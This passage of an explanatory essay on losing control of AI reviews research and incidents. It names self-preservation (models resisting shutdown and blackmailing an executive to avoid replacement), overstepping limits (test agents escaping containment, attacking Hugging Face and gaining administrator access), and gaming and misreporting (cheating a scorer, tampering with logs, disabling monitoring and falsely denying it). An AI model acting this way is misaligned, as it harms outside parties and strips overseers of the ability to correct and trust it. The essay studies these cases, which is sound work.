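In the original version, the models had been told to finish the maths and then learned that they would be shut down before they could. Rajamanoharan and Nanda argue in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that this conflict explains the resistance. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted it as complying only if it immediately requested the next problem, so even looking at a file first was a failure. Gemini complied 7% of the time with no instruction about shutdown, and 84% of the time when told in advance to allow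 it.

The researchers then clarified that shutdown mattered more than the maths and that the model should keep asking for problems. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, even when told that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time.

In another version, the shutdown request came after the maths was finished. All three models accepted it every time, without any special instructions. A model that valued its own survival would have had as much reason to resist after finishing the maths as before, so this is good evidence that the unfinished task caused the resistance.

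Palisade's researchers also think the models were mainly trying to complete the task, but people still disagree about how worrying that is. A critic of the DeepMind study pointed out that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its work already follows the logic of instrumental convergence. A clear instruction may outweigh that logic in one test, but developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a more capable agent might find. One of the researchers replied that wanting to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency to stay in operation, and that the experiment gave no extra evidence of such a tendency.

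Palisade's clarifications of the instructions also worked less well than DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's version of the test. Small differences in wording evidently matter a great deal, which is a problem for a company that must write instructions for thousands of situations it hasn't tested.

### Newer models and ordinary work

A shutdown warning in the middle of a set of maths problems is unusual, and Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) used more ordinary work. The study took recordings of agents doing programming and other computer tasks, inserted a shutdown request at various points, and asked a model what it would do next. It ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models from 2026. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from an authorised person.

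Most of the time they stopped. They failed to do so in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 1.4% on recordings of real developers' work, and 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2. The differences between models were large, as the Terminal-Bench results show:

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
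| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The last column covers tests in which the researchers hid a shutdown request in a file the agent read during its work and offered no signature check. An agent should ignore such a request, because anyone might have put it there. Gemini rarely refused a real request but usually obeyed a fake one, while Qwen ignored every fake request and nearly half of the real ones. Like Qwen, the defence software in the story of the strait mistakenly ignores a real request. Giving agents a way to check who was asking made them much more likely to stop, except for DeepSeek on these tasks.

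Doubt about who sent the request was the most common reason the models gave on Terminal-Bench, but it can't explain every failure. In the recordings of real developers' work, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine. Some of these models said the task came first or was nearly finished. After one budget warning, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", although the same message included an instruction to stop. Other failures were less serious. In 18.5% of them, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing shutdown, which looks more like confusion than defiance.

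These tests measured whether agents stopped when asked, not whether they would sabotage an off switch. If an agent keeps working after being asked to stop, a company can usually still end its program, though the agent could do damage before anyone noticed.

A few experiments suggest that models can interfere with oversight for reasons other than finishing a task. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers thought the models might be imitating how people protect one another in the text they were trained on, or might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Both explanations are guesses, but either would mean that an agent might interfere even when doing so wouldn't help it finish a task.

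### The blackmail experiment

In a study by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), models working as an email assistant at a fictional company learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut them down. Many threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%.

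Changing the instructions helped less than in most of the maths tests. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that models often disobeyed direct orders not to do harm. They also used blackmail more often when their written reasoning treated the situation as real.

The experiment let the models either accept being replaced or try blackmail, and ruled out appealing to anyone else at the company. The high blackmail rates therefore show what models did when the researchers had removed better options, and are weak evidence of how often an email assistant would blackmail someone at a real company.

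*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this criticism. It compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, researchers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed hours of video of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think AI researchers risk the same mistake when they rely on striking anecdotes, leave out comparison groups, and describe a model's output as if it revealed beliefs and desires.

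One of their examples is a widely repeated story that GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. They also point out that a model told both to finish a task and to shut down has contradictory orders. They argue that nobody would be alarmed if a model wavered after being told to recommend one dessert and then learning that another was better.

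The critics don't claim that scheming is impossible, and researchers have since met some of their demands. DeepMind's test with the shutdown after the maths provides the kind of comparison they asked for, and Biyani and colleagues report rates from thousands of tests instead of a few memorable conversations. The blackmail study is harder to defend. It shows that the models were capable of blackmail, but its design makes it a poor measure of how likely they were to try it elsewhere.

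The blackmail test is even less informative for newer models. Anthropic reports substantial progress in reducing blackmail in later versions of Claude. However, the company's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Willison, says that the model often remarked that the scenarios were tests. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the results. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test might behave differently when it doesn't detect one.

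### The attack on Hugging Face

The strongest evidence is an incident that nobody staged to study resistance to oversight. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

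OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but some of them found that they could leave one another messages through a shared service for downloading software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

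The agents divided the work without human direction. Some coordinated, some looked for weaknesses, and others recruited helpers. By 11 July they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and they obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its own and locked them out on 13 July.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it give the main dates:

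- **12 May:** During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents.
- **Late May:** An internal team sees an agent using the messages, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security alert leads staff to the messages. They decide that the test doesn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** After the agents' activity crashes the shared service, staff take it offline. The rebuilt version no longer contains the messages.
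- **7 July:** OpenAI restarts its hacking tests. A day later, agents are leaving messages again.
- **11 July:** The agents break into Hugging Face's servers.
- **19 July:** A new alert reveals that agents have gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI detected the agents eight days after the break-in and nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw the warning signs. The people in charge of the response in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. They fixed the weakness they had found and restarted the tests, but the agents then found another weakness.

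Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the agents. Staff ended the tests, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and locked away the research model. OpenAI says it had shut down all known work involving that family of models by 23 July, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

### What the agents were trying to do

Each agent had to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

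Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted the flags at once and passed, but they had read a paper about the test and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they got the flags and fail them for cheating. After that, they mostly tried to get around this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer.

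The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that the agents were like students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them.

Some agents also tampered with records of their own actions to mislead the scorer, which could have misled people who read them later. But both investigations found little sign that agents were trying to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, and that this was the main motive for about 60.

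The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, so this wasn't a simple misunderstanding. One concluded that the task was impossible and that others were already taking part in the attack, so "We should continue." A few refused to take part. At most six considered telling a person what was happening, but none did, because they thought it was not their job or saw no easy way.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. They ran experiments that could crash their own programs, and one did so after another agent had asked it to accept "permadeath". Many of these agents were short of time or believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose, but their behaviour is still hard to explain by a wish to stay in operation.

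OpenAI found that training had probably encouraged much of this. Some agents had earned rewards by cheating or by exploring off-limits parts of their environment, and this became more common as training went on. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents and to keep going for a long time. Both abilities are useful in an assistant, but here they helped agents that could not pass honestly.

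OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do without them. It estimates that the instructions and controls in its public products can make such attacks more than 100 times less likely. It also says that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That claim may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident, and a monitor tuned to one attack may miss a different one.

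### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' work, many millions of words long. They focused on 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine how the behaviour had developed in training or what the agents did afterwards on OpenAI's own network. They also did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned changes were adequate.

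The investigators couldn't question the research model that had driven the attack. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records, even though copies of it had taken part in the attack. They never caught it lying about what it found, but they couldn't be sure they would have noticed. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is therefore less certain than the number of messages or the dates of the attack.

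Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI chose the people who investigated it and decided what they could see. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they point out. An outside body with the power to demand records might have confirmed their account, but nobody outside OpenAI can currently check it.

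### Weakened monitoring and reckless hacking

In October 2026 OpenAI described two more cases, in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do this, and that one of them then falsely denied having done it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

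Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases from that summer in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless, because they dismissed evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

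Claude did more obvious harm to outsiders, but the OpenAI cases are more worrying for oversight. A company can correct a reckless agent if its monitoring works and the agent honestly reports what it did. An agent that weakens the monitoring and then denies it removes both protections, even if it was only trying to finish a routine job. In each case, though, the public is relying on a company's account of its own models.

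### Does runaway optimisation lead to interference?

These cases support part of the third link, from runaway optimisation to loss of control. In July the agents kept pursuing a passing score long after this had stopped serving the purpose of the test, which led them to break through the barriers OpenAI had put around them. The impossible tasks seem to have been a major factor. According to OpenAI's figures, an unsolved task came up in the agents' messages about 47 times as often as one a model had previously solved. This fits DeepMind's finding that models stopped resisting shutdown once they had nothing left to finish, but it was not a controlled experiment, and agents may also have worked longer on the harder tasks.

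Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. Perhaps the agents that called themselves a "collective" were partly playing a role picked up from fiction. Hugging Face would have had to repair its servers either way. An agent can interfere with oversight without having real desires, though whether it has them matters for predicting what it will do next.

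The evidence that interference leads to a lasting loss of control is much weaker. As far as the public evidence shows, people regained control in all of these cases. The agents depended on computers that OpenAI or Anthropic could switch off, and their goals were limited to the test they were working on. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, some agents told the others or waited for it to be restored. More capable agents with longer tasks might try harder to keep what they had gained, but none of these incidents tested that.

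However, nobody stopped the agents for several weeks, even though OpenAI could have. Most of the delay happened because people who saw part of what was happening did not realise how serious it was.

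## Could people lose the ability to intervene even if the AI does not resist?

They could, because intervening requires someone to notice that something is wrong, have the authority and the means to stop the system, and be willing to accept the consequences of stopping it. Any of these can be missing even if the AI does nothing to protect itself. For example, OpenAI responded slowly to its agents in 2026 mainly because it failed to notice the problem.

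Single organisations often temporarily lose the ability to intervene. The claim that a whole society could lose it permanently rests mostly on argument, and critics have good objections to it.

### Four requirements for intervention

People have to meet all four requirements to stop a system:

chance of stopping it = P(notice) × P(authority) × P(means) × P(willing)

Each probability assumes that people have met the earlier requirements. If all four are 90%, people stop the system about 66% of the time, and a perfect off switch would raise this only to 73%. An AI that actively interferes mainly lowers the chance that people have a working way to stop it or, if it hides what it is doing, the chance that they notice.

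The people who notice a fault may have no authority to fix it. From 1999 the British Post Office used an accounting program called Horizon, which wrongly reported that money was missing from local branches. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers for theft and false accounting. Many of them had noticed the errors but had no authority over the program. Horizon was ordinary software that could not resist being corrected, but the executives who controlled it insisted for years that it was reliable.

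People can also lose the means to intervene. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. But if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), thousands of people may have copies, and no one can switch them all off at once.

Intervening requires that the harm from stopping the AI be acceptable, and this requirement is the one most likely to get harder to meet over time. Suppose a hospital's AI system orders drugs and assigns beds, and a fault in it harms two patients a month. Repairing it would take a month, during which staff would have to do the work by hand. In the system's first year, when staff still remember how to do this, working by hand for a month might harm one patient, so the hospital should stop the system at once. Ten years later, few of the staff have ever worked without the system, and the same month might harm 20 patients.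 It would then take ten months for stopping the system to prevent as much harm as it caused, and managers would be tempted to put off the repair.

People can keep an AI system on because it is useful and still control it. A city wouldn't shut off its water over a small leak, though it still controls the supply. The danger is that the system comes to cause very large harm and shutting it off would cause even more.

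*Policy myopia* is the habit of neglecting important problems that attract little attention. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that it makes these failures reinforce one another. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement, people lose some of the expertise they would need to challenge the next decision. Eventually they still have votes and formal authority but little real power.

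### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the best-known argument that a whole society could lose the ability to intervene in this way. They think governments, economies and cultures have served people reasonably well largely because these systems needed people to function. AI could remove that need, and human influence would then fade even if no AI ever sought power.

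Governments have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence on citizens matters more as a check on governments than elections do, though elections are more visible.

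Suppose taxes on wages supply 70 of every 100 euros a government spends. A general strike would soon cost the government so much revenue that it would have to negotiate. If AI has replaced most workers and taxes on AI companies supply 90 of every 100 euros, a strike costs the government little. If software and drones have also replaced most soldiers, the government doesn't need to fear that the army will side with the strikers. Citizens can still vote, but the government risks much less by ignoring them.

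The closest comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Their governments can use the money to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army, and they have less reason to answer to everyone else. Norway is an exception, since it has great oil wealth and remains a democracy, but it was a stable democracy long before it found oil. This may mean that countries need strong institutions before the change begins.

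People could lose economic influence in a similar way. In the United States, about 60% of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Someone who loses their wages can no longer go on strike and has less to spend on the things they want companies to make.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income only shifts the burden, because people who live on state payments have less power over the state and it has more power over them. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the units of text that language models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense, but a government that lived on such a tax would, like an oil state, depend little on its citizens for revenue.

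The change could also be hard to notice, because the economy might grow quickly, crime might fall and public services might improve while people's influence declined. Ministers would still sign the laws, but AI systems would draft them and explain them to the ministers.

### Would owners and voters keep control?

One objection is that people would still own the companies. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes from 2025, Tom Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they did earn wages, governments could tax those wages heavily. Competition gives investors a reason to let AI manage their money, but not to give up ownership of it.

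Defenders of the argument reply that legal owners can lose real control over what they own. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend it. However, English kings noticed that they were losing power, and Charles I was executed after fighting a civil war to keep his.

Davidson also doubts that competition could disempower the few dozen people who lead the most important governments and AI companies. If their AI systems were honest, these leaders would learn what was coming, and they would be few enough to reach a deal. Davidson accepts that most other people might lose their influence, but calls this a concentration of power among humans. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though researchers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused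 by misalignment.

Voters could also object. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, partly answers the worry by noting that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.), one critic asked what would stop politicians from campaigning against a system that built monuments to AI while people starved. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue, but they expect politicians to rely so heavily on AI to write and interpret the law that the winner might be able to change very little. Their argument is more convincing for a slow loss of influence than for mass starvation, which nobody could overlook.

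A slow change would also give people time to understand it and respond, with better AI to help them. Davidson thinks handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be wise. Chin and colleagues define control as reliably achieving one's goals, and by that definition a competent and honest AI could increase people's control.

These are strong objections to the claim that every human would lose power. They offer little comfort to people who own no shares in an AI company, since it may not matter much to them whether an AI or a distant billionaire makes the decisions. But the difference matters for the four-step scenario, in which nobody can stop the systems, because a billionaire who can still switch off the AI has not lost control of it.

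### One failure in a vulnerable society

Stix and colleagues describe a route that could lead to loss of control much more suddenly. Society enters what they call a state of vulnerability when an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough access, authority and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. People could create this state by giving AI systems more access to keep up with competitors, or an AI system could create it by getting around its limits.

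The trigger could be misalignment or just a malfunction. For example, some older GPT models explained the word "distribute" when asked about one rare string of letters. Such an error is merely odd in a chatbot, but an equally unpredictable one in software that runs a national power grid could cause a blackout before anyone understood it.

Stix and colleagues conclude that in a vulnerable society "every deployment is a roll of the dice", and that it would be very unlikely to escape a loss of control for ever. They do not estimate the odds. If each deployment had a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of control, the chance of at least one in 1,000 deployments would be:

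1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

But this assumes that the risk never falls. If people learned enough from each deployment to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would stay below 0.2% no matter how many deployments followed. Nobody learns that fast, but airlines have made flying steadily safer for decades. The likelihood of a disaster therefore depends on whether safety improves faster than AI systems gain access to important things. In addition, most malfunctions are harmless, and many of the harmful ones end when someone restarts the system.

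They think the safest course is to avoid the state of vulnerability. If that fails, they recommend "perennial suspension", which means assuming that a loss of control could happen at any time and holding it off with emergency plans, constant monitoring and limits on what each system can affect.

### Persuading the people at the switch

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern AI, has argued since 2023 that AI systems more intelligent than people will talk them out of using the off switch. Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, reports Hinton's view that these systems will be very convincing because they will have learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli's works. Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, report that Hinton said in a speech in Shanghai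 that people would be like three-year-olds dealing with adults.

The argument assumes that AI agents will want to survive and gain control in order to achieve their goals, and that they will be far more persuasive than the people in charge of them. The experiments with champion debaters make the second assumption plausible, but the participants had agreed to a conversation, and an operator can refuse one. Unlike three-year-olds, a company can protect itself by deciding in advance when to shut a system down and forbidding operators to discuss the decision with it.

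A company can also give the shutdown switch to several people. If an AI could talk any one operator out of a shutdown 90% of the time, it would persuade all ten out of ten operators only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). This assumes that the operators decide independently, but an argument that convinces one may well convince the others. Giving more people the switch would also lead to more mistaken shutdowns.

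The AI might sometimes be right that it should not be switched off. If switching off a hospital system would kill patients, the operator needs to know that. A rule against listening to the AI protects operators from manipulation, but it also keeps them from hearing accurate warnings.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

An AI may not have to argue for its own survival if its users do. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for most users. Protests began within hours. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

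Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and 13% described relying on it, for example at work. Lai argues that taking away users' choice helped turn private complaints into a campaign for their rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are a poor guide to what most users felt, but the campaign continued. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme and found that nearly 10% were about user rights and the governance of AI.

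Altman said people's attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models they depended on was a mistake, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that he also promised plenty of notice before removing any model in the future.

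The reprieve for GPT-4o lasted six months. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had improved the personality of its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this could still have been hundreds of thousands of people, but they did not prevent the withdrawal.

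By then OpenAI faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) cites these concerns as a reason for the retirement, though OpenAI's announcement does not mention them. If the allegations are true, users' attachment to the model put some of them in danger and also made the model harder to withdraw.

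*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) suggests that regulators can effectively control a model's behaviour only before attachment to it spreads. The case only partly supports this claim, because OpenAI did withdraw the model after giving users time and alternatives. Users can also push for a withdrawal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how, earlier in 2025, OpenAI quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users reported that it flattered them excessively.

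OpenAI presented the original removal of GPT-4o as a product upgrade and could easily reverse it. A company trying to stop a dangerous system would have much stronger reasons not to back down. But GPT-4o's users could switch to another chatbot within minutes. People might be far more determined to keep an assistant that had managed their money and listened to their troubles for ten years.

### Preparing to intervene

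*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that AI companies decide in advance how staff should escalate a warning, and practise doing it. It also recommends that companies prepare ways to contain a system quickly, since containment may fail once the system controls significant resources. It suggests that governments protect whistleblowers and consider requiring companies to report incidents. A clear threshold might have helped OpenAI in June 2026, when its staff found the agents' messages and decided that the test could continue.

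The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of coming threats. It lists seven warning signs:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- attempts to avoid shutdown
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour

Warning levels run from 0, where nobody has seen any of these signs, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work. At level 1 the signs appear only in research, and at level 3 they appear repeatedly in real use.

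The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to assign a level. The agents gained unauthorized access, coordinated and tampered with records, which arguably covers three of the signs. Three signs in a single case, together with measurable harm, would point to level 4. But the description of level 4 also mentions widespread incidents in real use, and this attack began in a test.

All seven signs concern the behaviour of AI, so they would not reveal that a hospital's staff had forgotten how to work without it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures better suited to that problem, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how complex legislation has become.

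Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

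These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to the industry association Leaseurope, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

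The Act would not cover the defence software or the trading programs in the story of the strait, because it exempts military AI and does not list trading programs as a high-risk use. Where the Act does apply, Article 14 can give a hospital a way to stop its AI system, but it does not require the hospital to keep enough trained staff to do the work once the system is off.

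## How likely is a chain of four steps?

A chain of events can't be more likely than its least likely step, and it is usually much less likely. How much less depends on whether the steps tend to occur together. Nobody has measured the probability of any step in the scenario, so the figures people use are guesses or invented examples. Even a good estimate for the chain wouldn't show how likely people are to lose control of AI, because that could happen without some of the earlier steps.

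### Why a detailed story seems likely

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

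These answers can't both be right, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. The invasion made the story more convincing by giving the two countries a reason to break off relations. The story of the strait can mislead in the same way. Each added detail can only make it less likely, yet it may seem more likely than the bare claim that people will lose control of AI, because propaganda explains why voters accept automated weapons, and the weapons explain how a false alarm becomes a war.

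Thinking about the parts separately helps people judge how likely a combination is. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. When other students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, only 31% made this mistake.

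### Multiplying the steps

The probability that all four steps happen is:

P(all four) = P(persuasion) × P(delegation | persuasion) × P(runaway optimisation | persuasion and delegation) × P(loss of control | all three)

Steps are independent if the earlier ones don't change the probability of the later ones. If four independent steps each have a 50% chance, the probability that all four happen is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

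But the steps may share a cause. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a risky world, where each step has a 90% chance of happening, or a safe world, where each has a 10% chance, and that the steps are independent within each world.

| | Risky world | Safe world | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any one step | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of all four steps | 65.61% | 0.01% | 33% |

Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all four is now about five times as high, because each step that happens is evidence that we live in the risky world. Before anything happens, delegation has a 50% chance. Once persuasion has happened, the chance that we live in the risky world rises to 90%, and the chance of delegation rises to 82%. Once delegation has happened too, runaway optimisation has an 89% chance.

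In this example, no step causes any other. Preventing the propaganda would not have prevented the loss of control, although someone who watched all four steps happen in order might conclude that one had led to the other. A high probability that all four steps happen is therefore not evidence that any of them causes another.

### What the steps could have in common

The most obvious common cause is rapid growth in AI capabilities. A more capable model can argue better, do more useful work for a bank or an army, and find more ways to exploit flaws in how it is scored. It is also more likely to notice that someone plans to shut it down. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that AI capabilities tend to improve together. For example, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also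 good at helping that software escape detection. Yet most current AI risk models treat such factors as independent, partly because working out how they are related is so laborious. Four steps have six pairs that could be related, and ten steps have 45.

Forecasters also expect faster progress to be more dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are opinions about deaths, so they don't show that greater capability makes all four steps more likely, but they suggest that a forecast which ignores the pace of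 progress could be badly wrong.

Weak regulation could be another common cause. A government that does not restrict AI propaganda may also let firms automate risky decisions and fail to make them report accidents. Military rivalry could also affect several steps, by encouraging both automated weapons and propaganda against the enemy.

An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. Suppose each of the four steps would normally have a 50% chance, but visible damage from runaway optimisation frightens governments into acting, which cuts the chance of losing control to 20%. The chance of all four would then be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2.5%. Some forecasters in the survey expected warning events to lead to protective rules in this way. This can only work if people notice the damage and can still do something about it.

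### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made one of the best-known attempts to estimate AI risk by multiplying steps. The argument concerns AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

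| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
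| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking that did not fit all the premises. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Moderate changes to the premises could double the estimate. For example, raising the two 40% figures to 57% would be enough. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

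The estimate is also dated. By late 2026, companies were selling agents that make and carry out plans, and AI had beaten champion debaters at persuasion. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping the other figures would give about 10%.

This is not an estimate of the four-step scenario's probability, because none of the premises requires AI propaganda. Persuasion appears only as one of the abilities that could make a system powerful. Adding a successful propaganda campaign as a premise would lower the figure, unless such a campaign were certain to happen if the other premises were true.

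### Does splitting a claim make it seem too unlikely?

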